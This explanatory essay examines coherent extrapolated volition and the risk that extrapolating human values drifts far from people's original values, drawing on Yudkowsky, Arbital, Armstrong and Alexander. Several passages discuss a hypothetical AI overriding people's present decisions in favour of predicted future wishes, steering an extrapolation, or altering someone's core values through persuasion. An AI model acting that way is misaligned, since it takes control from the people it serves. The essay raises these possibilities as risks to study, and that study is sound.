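# The risks of letting an AI extrapolate human values into a coherent form

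## Extrapolated values and the 2004 proposal to make them an AI's goal

Extrapolating someone's values means working out what they would value under better conditions, such as more knowledge, more time or clearer thinking. The idea comes up in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, because people often ask for things that would not get them what they want. An ordinary assistant that follows a mistaken request does limited damage, but a system far more capable than any human could harm a whole civilisation by doing so. Some researchers have therefore proposed that such a system act on extrapolated values instead of instructions.

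The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Under CEV, an AI would predict what humanity would wish for after learning more and reflecting longer, and act where those wishes agree. The extrapolating agent is the AI that carries out the extrapolation or acts on its result.

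### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but a helper knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but defeat its purpose, since he wanted A only because he thought it held the diamond. He would have picked B had he known, and he will later wish he had. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

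Even here, it is not settled what counts as helping Fred. The helper could advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes in front of him, hand him B, burn box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time. Several of these get Fred the diamond, but they differ a good deal in how much he chooses for himself.

Fred's decision about the boxes differs from his volition only because he lacks one fact. Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer from the invented "Islets of Langerhans", where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what code a benevolent AI should run. To answer it, Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Versions of Fred who went through those years under slightly different circumstances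 would probably write different AIs, and the present Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Yet even now, without knowing what a paperclip or a solar system is, he would not want a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. Extrapolation can therefore answer some questions about what Fred wants much more firmly than others.

Arbital, a reference site that carried explanations of Yudkowsky's ideas, sorts the improvements into three kinds in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*: more accurate knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding, with some added self-control. For example, someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodwill, might stop after seeing a printout showing the bitterness behind the campaign.

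The second direction needs a filter because something can change a person's mind without being a reason to change it. Arbital's example is a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain of whoever looks at it. Only arguments that the person would accept as valid ways of changing her mind should count. The extrapolating agent would have to apply this filter, and it's hard to say where persuasion ends and hacking begins in cases less crude than the pixel pattern. If a pill would make you want to commit murder, taking it would not make murder right, because the theory extrapolates from your mind as it is without the pill.

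Arbital names the "reflective equilibrium" of the philosophers John Rawls and Nelson Goodman as one of the closest academic predecessors of this view. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together and seem to need no further revision. A woman who believes that one must always keep promises, but also thinks it fine to miss a promised lunch to drive a stranger to hospital, has not reached it. She has to qualify the principle or give up the judgement, and then check whether the change conflicts with her other beliefs. An extrapolating agent instead estimates where her reflection would lead, and may act before she has done any reflecting herself.

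### Coherence in one person and among many

The word "coherent" has two meanings in this debate. One person's preferences are coherent if they do not conflict with each other, while several people's wishes are coherent if they agree. Neither kind of coherence implies the other. Two people who each have consistent preferences can still want opposite things, and people whose own preferences conflict can all agree that they do not want to be poisoned.

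The usual argument that a person's preferences should be coherent is that incoherent ones can lose them money. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay for Arbital, gives an example with pizza. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free, and then the onion with mushroom, also for free. He accepts both offers. He now has the slice he began with and one cent less, and nothing in his preferences would stop him from repeating the cycle, which decision theorists call a money pump.

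No set of scores could represent this diner's preferences. Onion would need a higher score than pineapple, pineapple a higher score than mushroom, and mushroom a higher score than onion, so onion would have to score higher than itself. His behaviour is also a dominated strategy, meaning that another course of action, in this case keeping the first slice and the cent, is strictly better by his own preferences.

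A person can lose in this way without any visible cycle. In the same essay, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less. She would have lost nothing if she had bought and sold at the same price, whatever that price was.

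How the diner should repair his tastes is a separate matter. Three toppings allow six strict rankings, and any one of them would stop the pump. Asking for the smallest possible repair does not settle it either: three of the six rankings reverse just one of his stated preferences, so they tie. The argument supports having *some* consistent ranking and is silent on which. (Whether inconsistency is even a reason to change one's preferences is itself a matter of dispute.)

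Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the same circular tastes as a puzzle about how to help the diner. A helper could give him the topping he picks when all three are in front of him, or the one he would enjoy most. It could also let him choose and only make sure that the pizza is safe, since he certainly prefers it unpoisoned. A very capable helper could work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. But if that answer varied wildly with how the circle was explained to him, Arbital recommends dropping it and going back to one of the simpler options. This concedes that a person's considered view may depend on who explains things to him and how, and the proposed remedy is to do less for him.

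### What CEV would have an AI do

Yudkowsky defines CEV, in terms he admits are poetic, as what people would wish if they "knew more" and "thought faster", were more the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

The first condition covers Fred and the diamond. To illustrate the second, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. He uses "faster" broadly, to include thinking better.

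The third condition deals with desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and this belief would deepen as he matured, until he was horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This is easy to accept, partly because the reader already agrees with the side of Fred that rejects the killing. Applying the same reasoning to a conflict where the reader favours neither side would require an account of which part of a person should overrule the rest.

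The fourth condition brings in other people. People grow up among others, so a prediction that left out argument and company would describe someone unlike the real person. Yudkowsky also hopes that social life contains forces that make people kinder, and that the extrapolation would include them. Two further clauses give people a say over the procedure itself. It should count only the desires that a person would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

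Yudkowsky calls the procedure a "dynamic" and warns that the name doesn't guarantee a trustworthy result. For example, someone could imagine replacing a person with a potted plant, infer the person's wishes from how the leaves wave, and call that an extrapolation. Yudkowsky therefore proposes three provisional measures of how far to trust a result.

Spread is uncertainty about the outcome. If a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, her volition about bananas shows spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she were given it but would complain if she were denied it. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, the result would look obvious to her only after long education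 and argument. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

In Yudkowsky's first account, the AI has less licence to act as any of the three measures rises, and the case for "do this" weakens much faster than the case for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might be a decent reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

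Yudkowsky allows much less extrapolation between humans. A friend should not extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and should accept Fred's answer if he still disagrees after hearing the argument. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at this kind of prediction and that evolution has left them too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He exempts the AI because he thinks different kinds of mind need different precautions. The exemption looks reasonable for an AI that predicts well and has no stake in the answer, but the reasons for the human rule still apply to an AI that fails either condition.

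### What Yudkowsky wanted from it

The 2004 paper gives seven aims for CEV. The AI should protect people, their future and the better side of human nature. It should leave room for moral growth and keep humanity from forever wishing that the programmers had chosen differently. The programmers should not hijack the future, and nobody should have a motive to fight over the starting design. Humanity should stay in charge of its own destiny, and the AI should help people.

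Yudkowsky illustrates moral growth by pointing out that within living memory black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. He supposes that some normal practice of today will look just as bad later, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If people would predictably scream later, he writes, "the rules change now", meaning that an AI that could foresee their horror would act on it early.

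That fits awkwardly with keeping humanity in charge, and Yudkowsky proposes several ways to reconcile the two. The extrapolation gives some weight to a person's present decision, though the predictable horror of their future self may outweigh it. Direct voting takes over as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. The programmers may switch the AI off before it goes irrevocably into action, but they may not steer it. He also considers a "Last Judge", a single broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it.

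A judge from the present might reject a good future, however. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to the America of 1800, where even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But without a judge, a faulty design would run unchecked. Arbital describes this as a trade-off between catching errors and tempting people to override answers they dislike, and does not resolve it. Yudkowsky also suspects that a CEV that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would harm them, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He has a point, but the people it acted for would then have little basis for judging whether it had understood them, which makes the choice of whether to have a judge more important.

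### Where wishes diverge

Yudkowsky has rejected the reading, which the name invites, that an AI would press everyone's wishes into agreement. In a remark that opens Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition. Where reflection could lead to several different outcomes, the AI should keep the acceptable ones open rather than choose by itself. Under the 2004 paper, too, the AI should wait for humanity's decision where humanity's course is unpredictable. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object however their volition was extrapolated, but it should stay out of disagreements about pizza toppings, which would persist.

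Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one. He still expected a good deal of agreement to emerge, because many quarrels rest on factual errors or on impulses that people would disown, and because the wishes of people who love everyone add up while hatreds cancel each other out. The paper supports this only with examples. If the AI found nothing that humanity could be said to want, Yudkowsky wanted that accepted as the answer.

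So CEV as written does not simply force agreement, but its protection has gaps, and one opened before the paper was finished. Yudkowsky came to see CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what humanity would like to run next. He then worried that rules demanding wide agreement would make this procedure too hard to replace, since a strong enough majority might need to rewrite all of it without compromising. He kept the ban on guessing, but he made the rules that tie an AI's influence to the degree of agreement, including the cheesecake asymmetry, optional features of a pleasant world that might or might not be present at the start. The caution about "yes" was therefore no longer guaranteed in the step that decides everything after it.

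After a failed attempt, Yudkowsky allows a search through several definitions of what humanity "wants" until one produces a coherent output. The search must look only for coherence, cover a small space, accept the first adequate result, and submit it to a Last Judge. In his example, the search varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation. These limits leave another gap, because the search still favours definitions that yield agreement, whether or not they describe people well. According to Arbital, repeated attempts are dangerous because the definition that finally passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

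People outside the agreement have even less protection. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declined to include a bill of rights because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. A later version on Arbital added a fallback in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would accept or reject humanity's result as a whole. If the result was rejected, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the system down.

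The method used to combine people's wishes also matters. In a 2023 note on the same Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, with finding a serious flaw in one bargaining method. The method starts from the outcome that would follow if each person had an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The 1% chance that one of them becomes dictator would be enough of a threat for the group to claim the entire future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules the method out, and adds that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

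People have used the term more loosely since 2004. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry last edited in April 2026, they often use "CEV" to mean what an idealised version of one person would want, without reference to an AI. This usage drops the test of agreement among many people and leaves only the conflicts within one person. The entry also lists the proposal's two main problems, which are that human values may not converge and that the proposal is difficult to build.

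### The ancient Greeks and their machine

The main argument for extrapolating human values is that our current values may contain errors nobody has noticed yet. In Arbital's example, if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values directly, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have been stuck with that goal. People today who want to install liberal democratic values are in a similar position. They would probably want to adjust their definition after further discussion, but the original could stay in force for a million years.

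It is harder to say what the Greeks should have done instead. Arbital's answer is to specify which *kinds* of change in moral belief count as progress. A change counts if it comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better, and the machine follows such changes whatever conclusions they lead to. Telling the machine to do "what is right" would not specify anything it could compute, and letting its values change freely would not help, since most changes are not improvements. The Greeks could also have had it predict what civilisation would think in a thousand years and act on that. But the machine's own actions would affect those thousand years, and without its interference people might by then have ruined their minds in a self-modification accident.

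Yudkowsky's 2004 version imagines Al-Qaeda programmers, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, who wonder what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. "Study the Qur'an" is useless, because he would not listen. They need advice that could correct even his errors, which means advice that they could follow themselves, and they conclude that the AI should extrapolate the values of everyone in the world. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into a machine, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither, but both could accept a machine that weighs the evidence.

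This is a strong argument against permanently writing one's present values into a machine, but a weaker one for CEV in particular. The Greek goal looks absurd to people who already hold later values, but it does not follow that extrapolating from Greek minds would have led anywhere near those values, or anywhere better. The comparison with physics also assumes that moral disputes concern facts, as disputes about electrons do, or at least that people start from similar enough questions. Arbital describes this last condition as unlikely to hold for every human. The Greeks could also have built a machine for limited tasks and left the large questions to people who could still change their minds. Arbital recommends roughly this for any first project and treats CEV as a possible goal for the second.

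A procedure for improving values has three main risks that a fixed list of values does not. First, the extrapolating agent may steer the process towards a result that suits it. Second, the process may allow many equally admissible results, leaving the agent or its designers to pick one. Third, reconciling conflicting values quickly may discard some that slow, unpressured reflection would have kept.

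## A chain of approved changes that ends where the person would never have gone

Extrapolation can go badly wrong even if nobody steers it and the person approves every change along the way. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued this in "Mahatma Armstrong" (2013), a post about what might become of his own values. He objected mainly to the word "extrapolated" in CEV. He saw no reason to trust humanity's extrapolated volition, or even his own.

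### Seven revisions

The story begins with Armstrong 1, the real man, who wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 does, and wants to go further, so he makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and somewhat more altruistic towards animals. Armstrong 3 cannot see why humans should count for more than animals, and extends equal concern to every sentient creature. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has a clear definition of sentience, and extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 finds life just as hard to define, because of cases like viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 thinks the right observer could find beauty in anything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 then notices that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that he should try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects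 in permanent stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. Other chains might end in complete indifference, or in negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. He might trust the person he wants to be to act well, but not to choose the next self well, least of all several selves later. He also does not count it in favor of Armstrong 7's values that they started from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have started from his own too.

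One could object that a torturer forces the change, whereas Armstrong 1 would have gone through these changes willingly. Armstrong answers that now he knows where they lead, he wants to change differently. Perhaps he should not become more altruistic, should leave his own motives alone, or should learn less. All these kinds of growth appeal to him, but if together they lead to Armstrong 7, he will have to give one up. Where the conflict is large, he wants his initial values to take priority.

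Readers of the post pointed out that several steps rest on bad arguments. A blurred boundary between living and non-living things does not make the difference unimportant, and deciding to value all worthwhile things only means valuing whatever is valuable. CEV also assumes that the person thinks better at each stage, so Armstrong 5 should catch such mistakes more easily than Armstrong 1. This is a fair criticism of the story as told, but better thinking only protects against faulty arguments. A later self can reason correctly from a value that an earlier change introduced.

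In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander tells a story in which Gandhi becomes a murderer without anyone making a bad argument. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. He accepts a million for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, but no more, the original Gandhi would want to stop after five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95% of his original reluctance, and he is happy to go down to 90%. The offers continue until Gandhi is killing people in the streets of Delhi. None of these Gandhis needs to hold conflicting preferences, and unlike the diner in the money pump, Gandhi gets richer at every step.

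### A rule that looks only at the final state

Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) gives a more general diagnosis. Someone trying to reach reflective equilibrium stops when she no longer feels any urge to change her moral views or her rules for revising them. She therefore judges her final morality only by its own standards. She can hope that her original values shaped the result, but the test for stopping doesn't check the result against them. A terrible result of CEV would pass the same test, because it too would be coherent and would call for no further extrapolation.

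In *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018), Armstrong calls such tests local because they end extrapolation when the current state is stable, regardless of where it began. In one of his examples, the lotus-eaters have followed pleasure into a stupor they do not want to leave. In another, minds copied into computers compete so hard for efficiency that they strip away their own identities, until nobody is left who could want anything changed.

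Armstrong uses a small game to show how far such a process can go. Two players each name a whole number from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower number in euros, and whoever named it alone gets two euros extra. (This version is slightly altered, because under Armstrong's payoffs the player with the higher number gains nothing by dropping below his rival.) Both start at 100 and would receive 100 euros each. The first player drops to 99, which raises his payment to 101. The second would now get 99, so he drops to 98 and gets 100. They go on undercutting each other until one is at 0 and the other at 1, where neither can gain by moving. Their combined payment has fallen from 200 euros to two, although each move raised the payment of the player who made it. With a larger starting number they would have lost more.

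One reader objected that stability is not what makes these futures bad, since a world that swung forever between lotus-eaters and mindless efficiency would be about as bad as either. That is true, but it is no defense of the local rule. Stable and unstable futures can both be terrible, so the fact that a process has settled is very weak evidence that it has settled somewhere good.

Errors make matters worse because they are more likely to end the process early than to prolong it. Armstrong's example is a person who wants to preserve human cultures and also believes in individual freedom. The two values conflict when, for example, a small community can survive only if its children stay in it. Balancing them takes long and careful work, while dropping either one ends the conflict at once. If she drops one by mistake, she has no inconsistency left to prompt another revision and no reason to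 look for the value she dropped. In a long process, small early errors can also lead to very different outcomes.

Another reader thought that this gets consistency wrong. He argued that dropping a value does not make a morality consistent with the one it came from, and that a person who noticed the discrepancy could go back and repair it. But to notice it, she would have to compare her present values with her original ones, and a local rule does not require this. He also gave a good example of losing a value without any conflict. Westerners have largely stopped honouring their ancestors, although the practice fits well enough with their other values. Honouring ancestors takes effort, the ancestors do not complain when it stops, and other values are easier to satisfy.

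### How long a value lasts

How much this matters depends on how often values disappear and how often they return. Nobody has measured either rate for an extrapolation, so the following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of dropping a particular value, and a dropped value never comes back. The chance that the value survives *n* revisions is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37% after 100 revisions and 0.7% after 500. Someone with ten such values, each at the same independent risk, would on average have fewer than four left after 100 revisions, and would have about a one in 23,000 chance of keeping all ten.

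Now suppose that a missing value has a 2% chance of coming back at each revision, while a present value still has a 1% chance of being lost. In the long run, losses and recoveries balance, so 0.01*p* = 0.02(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the time that the value is present. This gives *p* = 2/3. After 500 revisions, the value has a 67% chance of being present, compared with 0.7% without recoveries.

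Greater care at each step has a weaker effect. If care cut the risk of loss to 0.1% but nothing ever came back, the value would have a 61% chance of surviving 500 revisions, but after 5,000 its chance would again be 0.7%. Care only delays the loss, while even a modest chance of recovery prevents it from becoming permanent. (Slower change might help here, by giving people time to notice what has gone missing.)

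The least realistic assumption here is that the rates are constant. Values that conflict with others are the most likely to be lost and the least likely to return, because restoring one would also restore the conflict. Societies sometimes recover values they have dropped, partly because books and dissenters preserve them. An extrapolation that replaces each self with its successor keeps no dissenters unless the designers store the earlier selves and consult them.

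### Judging each step or the whole change

Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare, has a chain of steps that serious philosophers defend. This chain is harder to dismiss than Armstrong 7's, which includes some poor reasoning. Alexander goes through the steps in *Book Review* (2022), which discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Alexander rates happiness from −100 to 100, where a person at 0 does not care whether she lives or dies.

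World A has five billion people with well-being at 100. World B has the same people plus another five billion at 80, added without making anyone worse off. B looks better, since it only adds people who are glad to be alive. World C has ten billion people, all at 95. It looks better than B because it is more equal and happier on average. Repeating these two steps leads from C to a larger, slightly less happy world, and so on.

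| World | People | Happiness of each | Total, in billions of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 | 500 |
| B | 10 billion | half at 100, half at 80 | 900 |
| C | 10 billion | 95 | 950 |
| Next | 20 billion | 90 | 1,800 |
| Next | 40 billion | 85 | 3,400 |

The chain ends in an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living, and each step counts as an improvement on the one before. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Alexander's final world has a trillion people at 0.01, which is too few, because their happiness would total only 10 billion points, a fiftieth of World A's. It would need more than 340 trillion people to exceed the total in the last row of the table.

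In *Integral versus differential ethics*, Armstrong distinguishes two ways to respond to such a chain of steps. Someone can reason differentially, accepting the conclusion because each step seems right, or integrally, rejecting at least one step because the conclusion is clearly wrong, even if he can find no other fault with the step. The names come from calculus, where an integral adds up many tiny changes. Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning in this case and thinks philosophers overuse the differential kind, since it is easier to take an idea apart than to defend it whole. Someone who relentlessly applied differential reasoning to "human life is valuable" might end up valuing the exchange of energy across the membranes of nerve cells.

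MacAskill accepts the repugnant conclusion. He suggests that a life just above zero wellbeing might be tolerable, and he was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement that leading to this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. But he also writes, in a passage from his book quoted in the essay *We owe the future, but why?*, that nobody should be extremely confident in any view of population ethics.

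Rather than go along, Alexander would deny that creating happy people is good. If someone proved that this denial requires him to let angry seagulls peck out his eyes, he would switch to other axioms, and if every set of axioms led somewhere terrible, he would stop extending axioms to infinity. He then imagines a friendly AI offering to move him from World A to something that looks better, and he asks whether this will eventually end with the seagulls. The AI admits that it has 28 switches in mind, each obviously better than the last, and that the twenty-eighth leads to the present world, but with seagulls pecking out his eyes. He therefore declines the first switch, though he grants that it looks like an improvement and that he may be giving something up.

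A person who approves every step and rejects the end result has circular preferences. He ranks B above A, C above B, and so on, but ranks A above the last world. In principle this exposes him to a money pump like the diner's, though Alexander avoids this by declining the first trade. His policy needs an AI that can foresee the whole chain and will describe it honestly. Without one, he would have to judge each offer on its own merits, and each would look good.

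Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had mistaken a sign of error for a choice between methods. They argued that if a person approves each step but rejects the overall change, at least one of those judgments is wrong, and the person should recheck both because the conflict doesn't show which. Armstrong replied that there is no correct answer to recover when the judgments are about values, so a person who chooses what to correct is choosing which values to keep. If he is right, an extrapolating agent that resolves such a conflict is also choosing which of the person's values to keep.

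In the repugnant conclusion, one person with fixed values looks at every world in the chain, so he can compare the last with the first. In the cases of Armstrong 7 and the murderous Gandhi, each change also alters the person who will evaluate the next one. Someone must therefore decide whose values to use when judging the whole change, and Armstrong picks those of the first self. In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued* (2015), he proposed that an AI could use ordinary step-by-step tests such as self-consistency, with an overriding test that stops the process if it goes too far. He admits that the stopping point would be fairly arbitrary, and compares it to the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain makes the difference between a heap and a few grains of sand.

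### Which step should the AI refuse?

In the comments on Armstrong's 2013 post, a reader suggested showing the AI the seven steps as an example of what CEV should not do. Yudkowsky wrote the AI's reply, in which it notes the example and asks which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. As the exchange continues, the human admits he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, then asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe.

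This is a serious demand on a designer, because the next bad chain will not involve rocks, and a machine that has only memorised this one would not recognise it. The readers also disagreed about which of the seven steps was the forbidden one. One chose the first, because it would be a strange coincidence to get a few steps right without knowing what one was doing. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps had reasons behind them.

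Alexander's Gandhi can limit how far his values change even though no pill does more harm than the one before. Before taking any, he can swear to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. The fence works because Gandhi chooses it while he still cares about peace, and because his later self, who would like to move it, would have to break his oath or lose his possessions.

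So the lack of a principled place to stop does not mean that every step should be allowed. But a fence is hard to place in practice. Gandhi knows how far he has gone because the pills come in percentages, while nobody has a comparable scale for the distance between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 4. A fence also needs someone outside the process to enforce it, as the friend holding Gandhi's valuables does, and there may be no one who can do this for a very capable extrapolating agent.

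### The eighteenth-century veto

If a person's original self can reject where a chain of changes ends, he can also reject moral progress. One reader imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. Like Armstrong, this man judges the change by its endpoint. Another reader concluded that if an AI made a change only when the person's present values approved of everything it would lead to, it would never free a committed racist from his racism. A third compared Armstrong to children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and who try to prevent it.

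This objection seriously weakens a simple veto. One proposed repair is to simulate an argument between the first self and the last, and to adopt the later values only if the first self is convinced. If he accepts the case for stage 4 but not for stage 7, the extrapolation stops at the last stage he can be persuaded to accept. But "convinced" would have to exclude hypnosis and clever manipulation, and the people of stage 7 might consider hypnosis a polite way to talk to slower minds. The proposer then wanted each side to have all the relevant facts, but another reader pointed out that an AI able to pick out the morally relevant facts would already have solved most of the problem. The proposer eventually accepted that some racists would remain unpersuaded and that their extrapolated values would stay racist.

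Unlike Armstrong 1's views, the eighteenth-century man's opposition rests at least partly on false beliefs about the people whose rights he denies. Better information might therefore change his mind by his own standards, as it would change Fred's choice of box. Between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7, nobody discovers anything about animals, viruses or rocks, and the values change only because these things are reclassified. An agent could therefore let new facts change a person's conclusions freely, but be more suspicious of changes in what he ultimately cares about. That would help with prejudice based on error, but not with contempt that doesn't depend on false beliefs, or with the children, who will not learn any fact that makes play less fun. In those cases a rule that prevents bad drift also prevents some good change, and a designer has to decide how much bad drift to risk and how much good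 change to give up.

### What a small number of endpoints would mean

A reader proposed studying where the process ends for many different starting points. The places where it can settle are called attractors, states that draw in everything near them. If there are few attractors, the procedure determines the result more than the person's original values do. He argued that if there were ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors, this would show that the process is flawed. He thought it would also show that there is no single moral truth for the process to find, since if there were one, every starting point would lead to the same endpoint.

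Someone else asked why that should count as a flaw, since most searches for a good solution have far fewer acceptable endpoints than starting points, and morality could be the same. This seems right, but we can't tell from the number of endpoints whether the process discarded mistakes or things worth keeping. In the example, an average of ten billion starting points would end at each attractor, so the process would discard most of what distinguished one person's values from another's. People can converge because they got something right, as when they add up the same column of figures correctly, but they may also all end up wanting the same thing because they took the same addictive drug.

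Telling these cases apart requires either independent evidence that the endpoints are good or a reason to trust the process that reaches them. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts to discover, may think they have such a reason. Armstrong is wary of this because whatever counts as finding the moral facts becomes another local stopping rule. He says that if the destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. He adds that a realist who expects a good destination loses little by tying it to present values as well. That last claim is too strong, because some moral realists expect the truth to horrify us. If they are right, tying the destination to present values would do the most harm where people most needed correcting.

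### Penalising distance from the starting point

Armstrong's main remedy is to penalise an extrapolation for moving too far from where it began. He does not give a formula, but the idea amounts to choosing the values *V* that maximise

C(*V*) − λ × d(*V*₀, *V*),

where C measures how well *V* resolves the person's conflicts, *V*₀ is the starting point, d is the distance between the two, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the stopping rule is local again. If λ is very large, the person's present values stay fixed, as with the ancient Greeks and their machine.

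Armstrong considers two other measures. Removing the agent's power to steer would help, but he expects it to turn a targeted search into a random walk, which can still drift far from the person's original values. He is doubtful about restricting how the agent treats people, for instance by allowing only relaxed conversation. Designers would have to define "relaxed conversation", and a rule that is safe between humans may not be safe with a far more capable AI, which might change someone's core values just by talking to them.

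The difficulty with the penalty is how to measure distance. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the 2018 post, considered a standard measure called the Jaccard distance, though he doubted it was a good choice. It compares two sets of values by dividing the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either, then subtracting the result from 1. Suppose a person starts with ten values. If she keeps all ten and gains ten more, the distance is 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. If she loses five and gains none, it is 1 − 5/10, which is also 0.5. If she loses only her objection to cruelty, it is 1 − 9/10, or 0.1.

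Sotala also argued that distant values need not be bad. He cares about nature, literature, democracy and the human species, among other things, but he would not mind if his descendants replaced them all with something incomprehensible, provided those descendants were happy and did not suffer much. Armstrong answered that Sotala then values these things for himself but not necessarily for everyone, so their loss among his descendants would not count as distance. This answer is reasonable, but it means that nobody can measure the distance before working out what a person values, for whom and how strongly, which extrapolation was supposed to discover.

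Armstrong suggested another measure for agents whose preferences can be written as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. Let E_V(U) be the score, according to U, of the world that an agent maximising V would bring about. The distance from U to V is then

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U).

The distance from U to V is the number of points lost, as scored by U, when an agent pursuing V replaces an agent pursuing U. Suppose each agent has 100 units of money to spend. Under U, each unit spent on parks scores 1 point and each unit spent on libraries scores 0.9. Under V, libraries score 1 and monuments score 0.9. Under W, monuments score 1. Nothing else scores points under any of the three. An agent pursuing U buys parks and scores 100 under U, while an agent pursuing V buys libraries and scores 90 under U. The distance from U to V is therefore 10, and so is the distance from V to W. But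 an agent pursuing W buys monuments, which score 0 under U, so the distance from U to W is 100.

Armstrong notes that the measure breaks the triangle inequality, which requires a direct route to be no longer than a detour. It is also asymmetric, because U loses 10 points if V takes over, but V loses all 100 if U does. Breaking the triangle inequality is useful in a measure of drift, because two changes that each sacrifice a tenth of what the current self wants can together sacrifice everything the original self wanted, as happens to Gandhi. A penalty that compared each self only with the one before would miss this, so each new self has to be compared with the original.

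But people do not have utility functions, as Armstrong says, and a designer who knew U could have the AI pursue it directly. The result also depends on how many resources it takes to produce different things. One reader imagined values that would use the universe's resources to produce units of pleasure instead of flourishing human lives. Such values may be very far from ours if pleasure takes a thousandth of the resources that flourishing does, but if it takes a millionth, values quite close to ours might recommend the same thing.

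Measuring complexity instead has the same eighteenth-century problem. A commenter on the 2015 post suggested that no resolution of a conflict should be allowed to make a person's morality simpler, and Armstrong said that he had proposed something similar. This would stop someone from ending the conflict between cultures and freedom by deleting one of them. But as another commenter pointed out, a morality with different rules for different races becomes simpler when its holder adopts one set of rules for everyone, and a strict ban on simplification would rule out that change.

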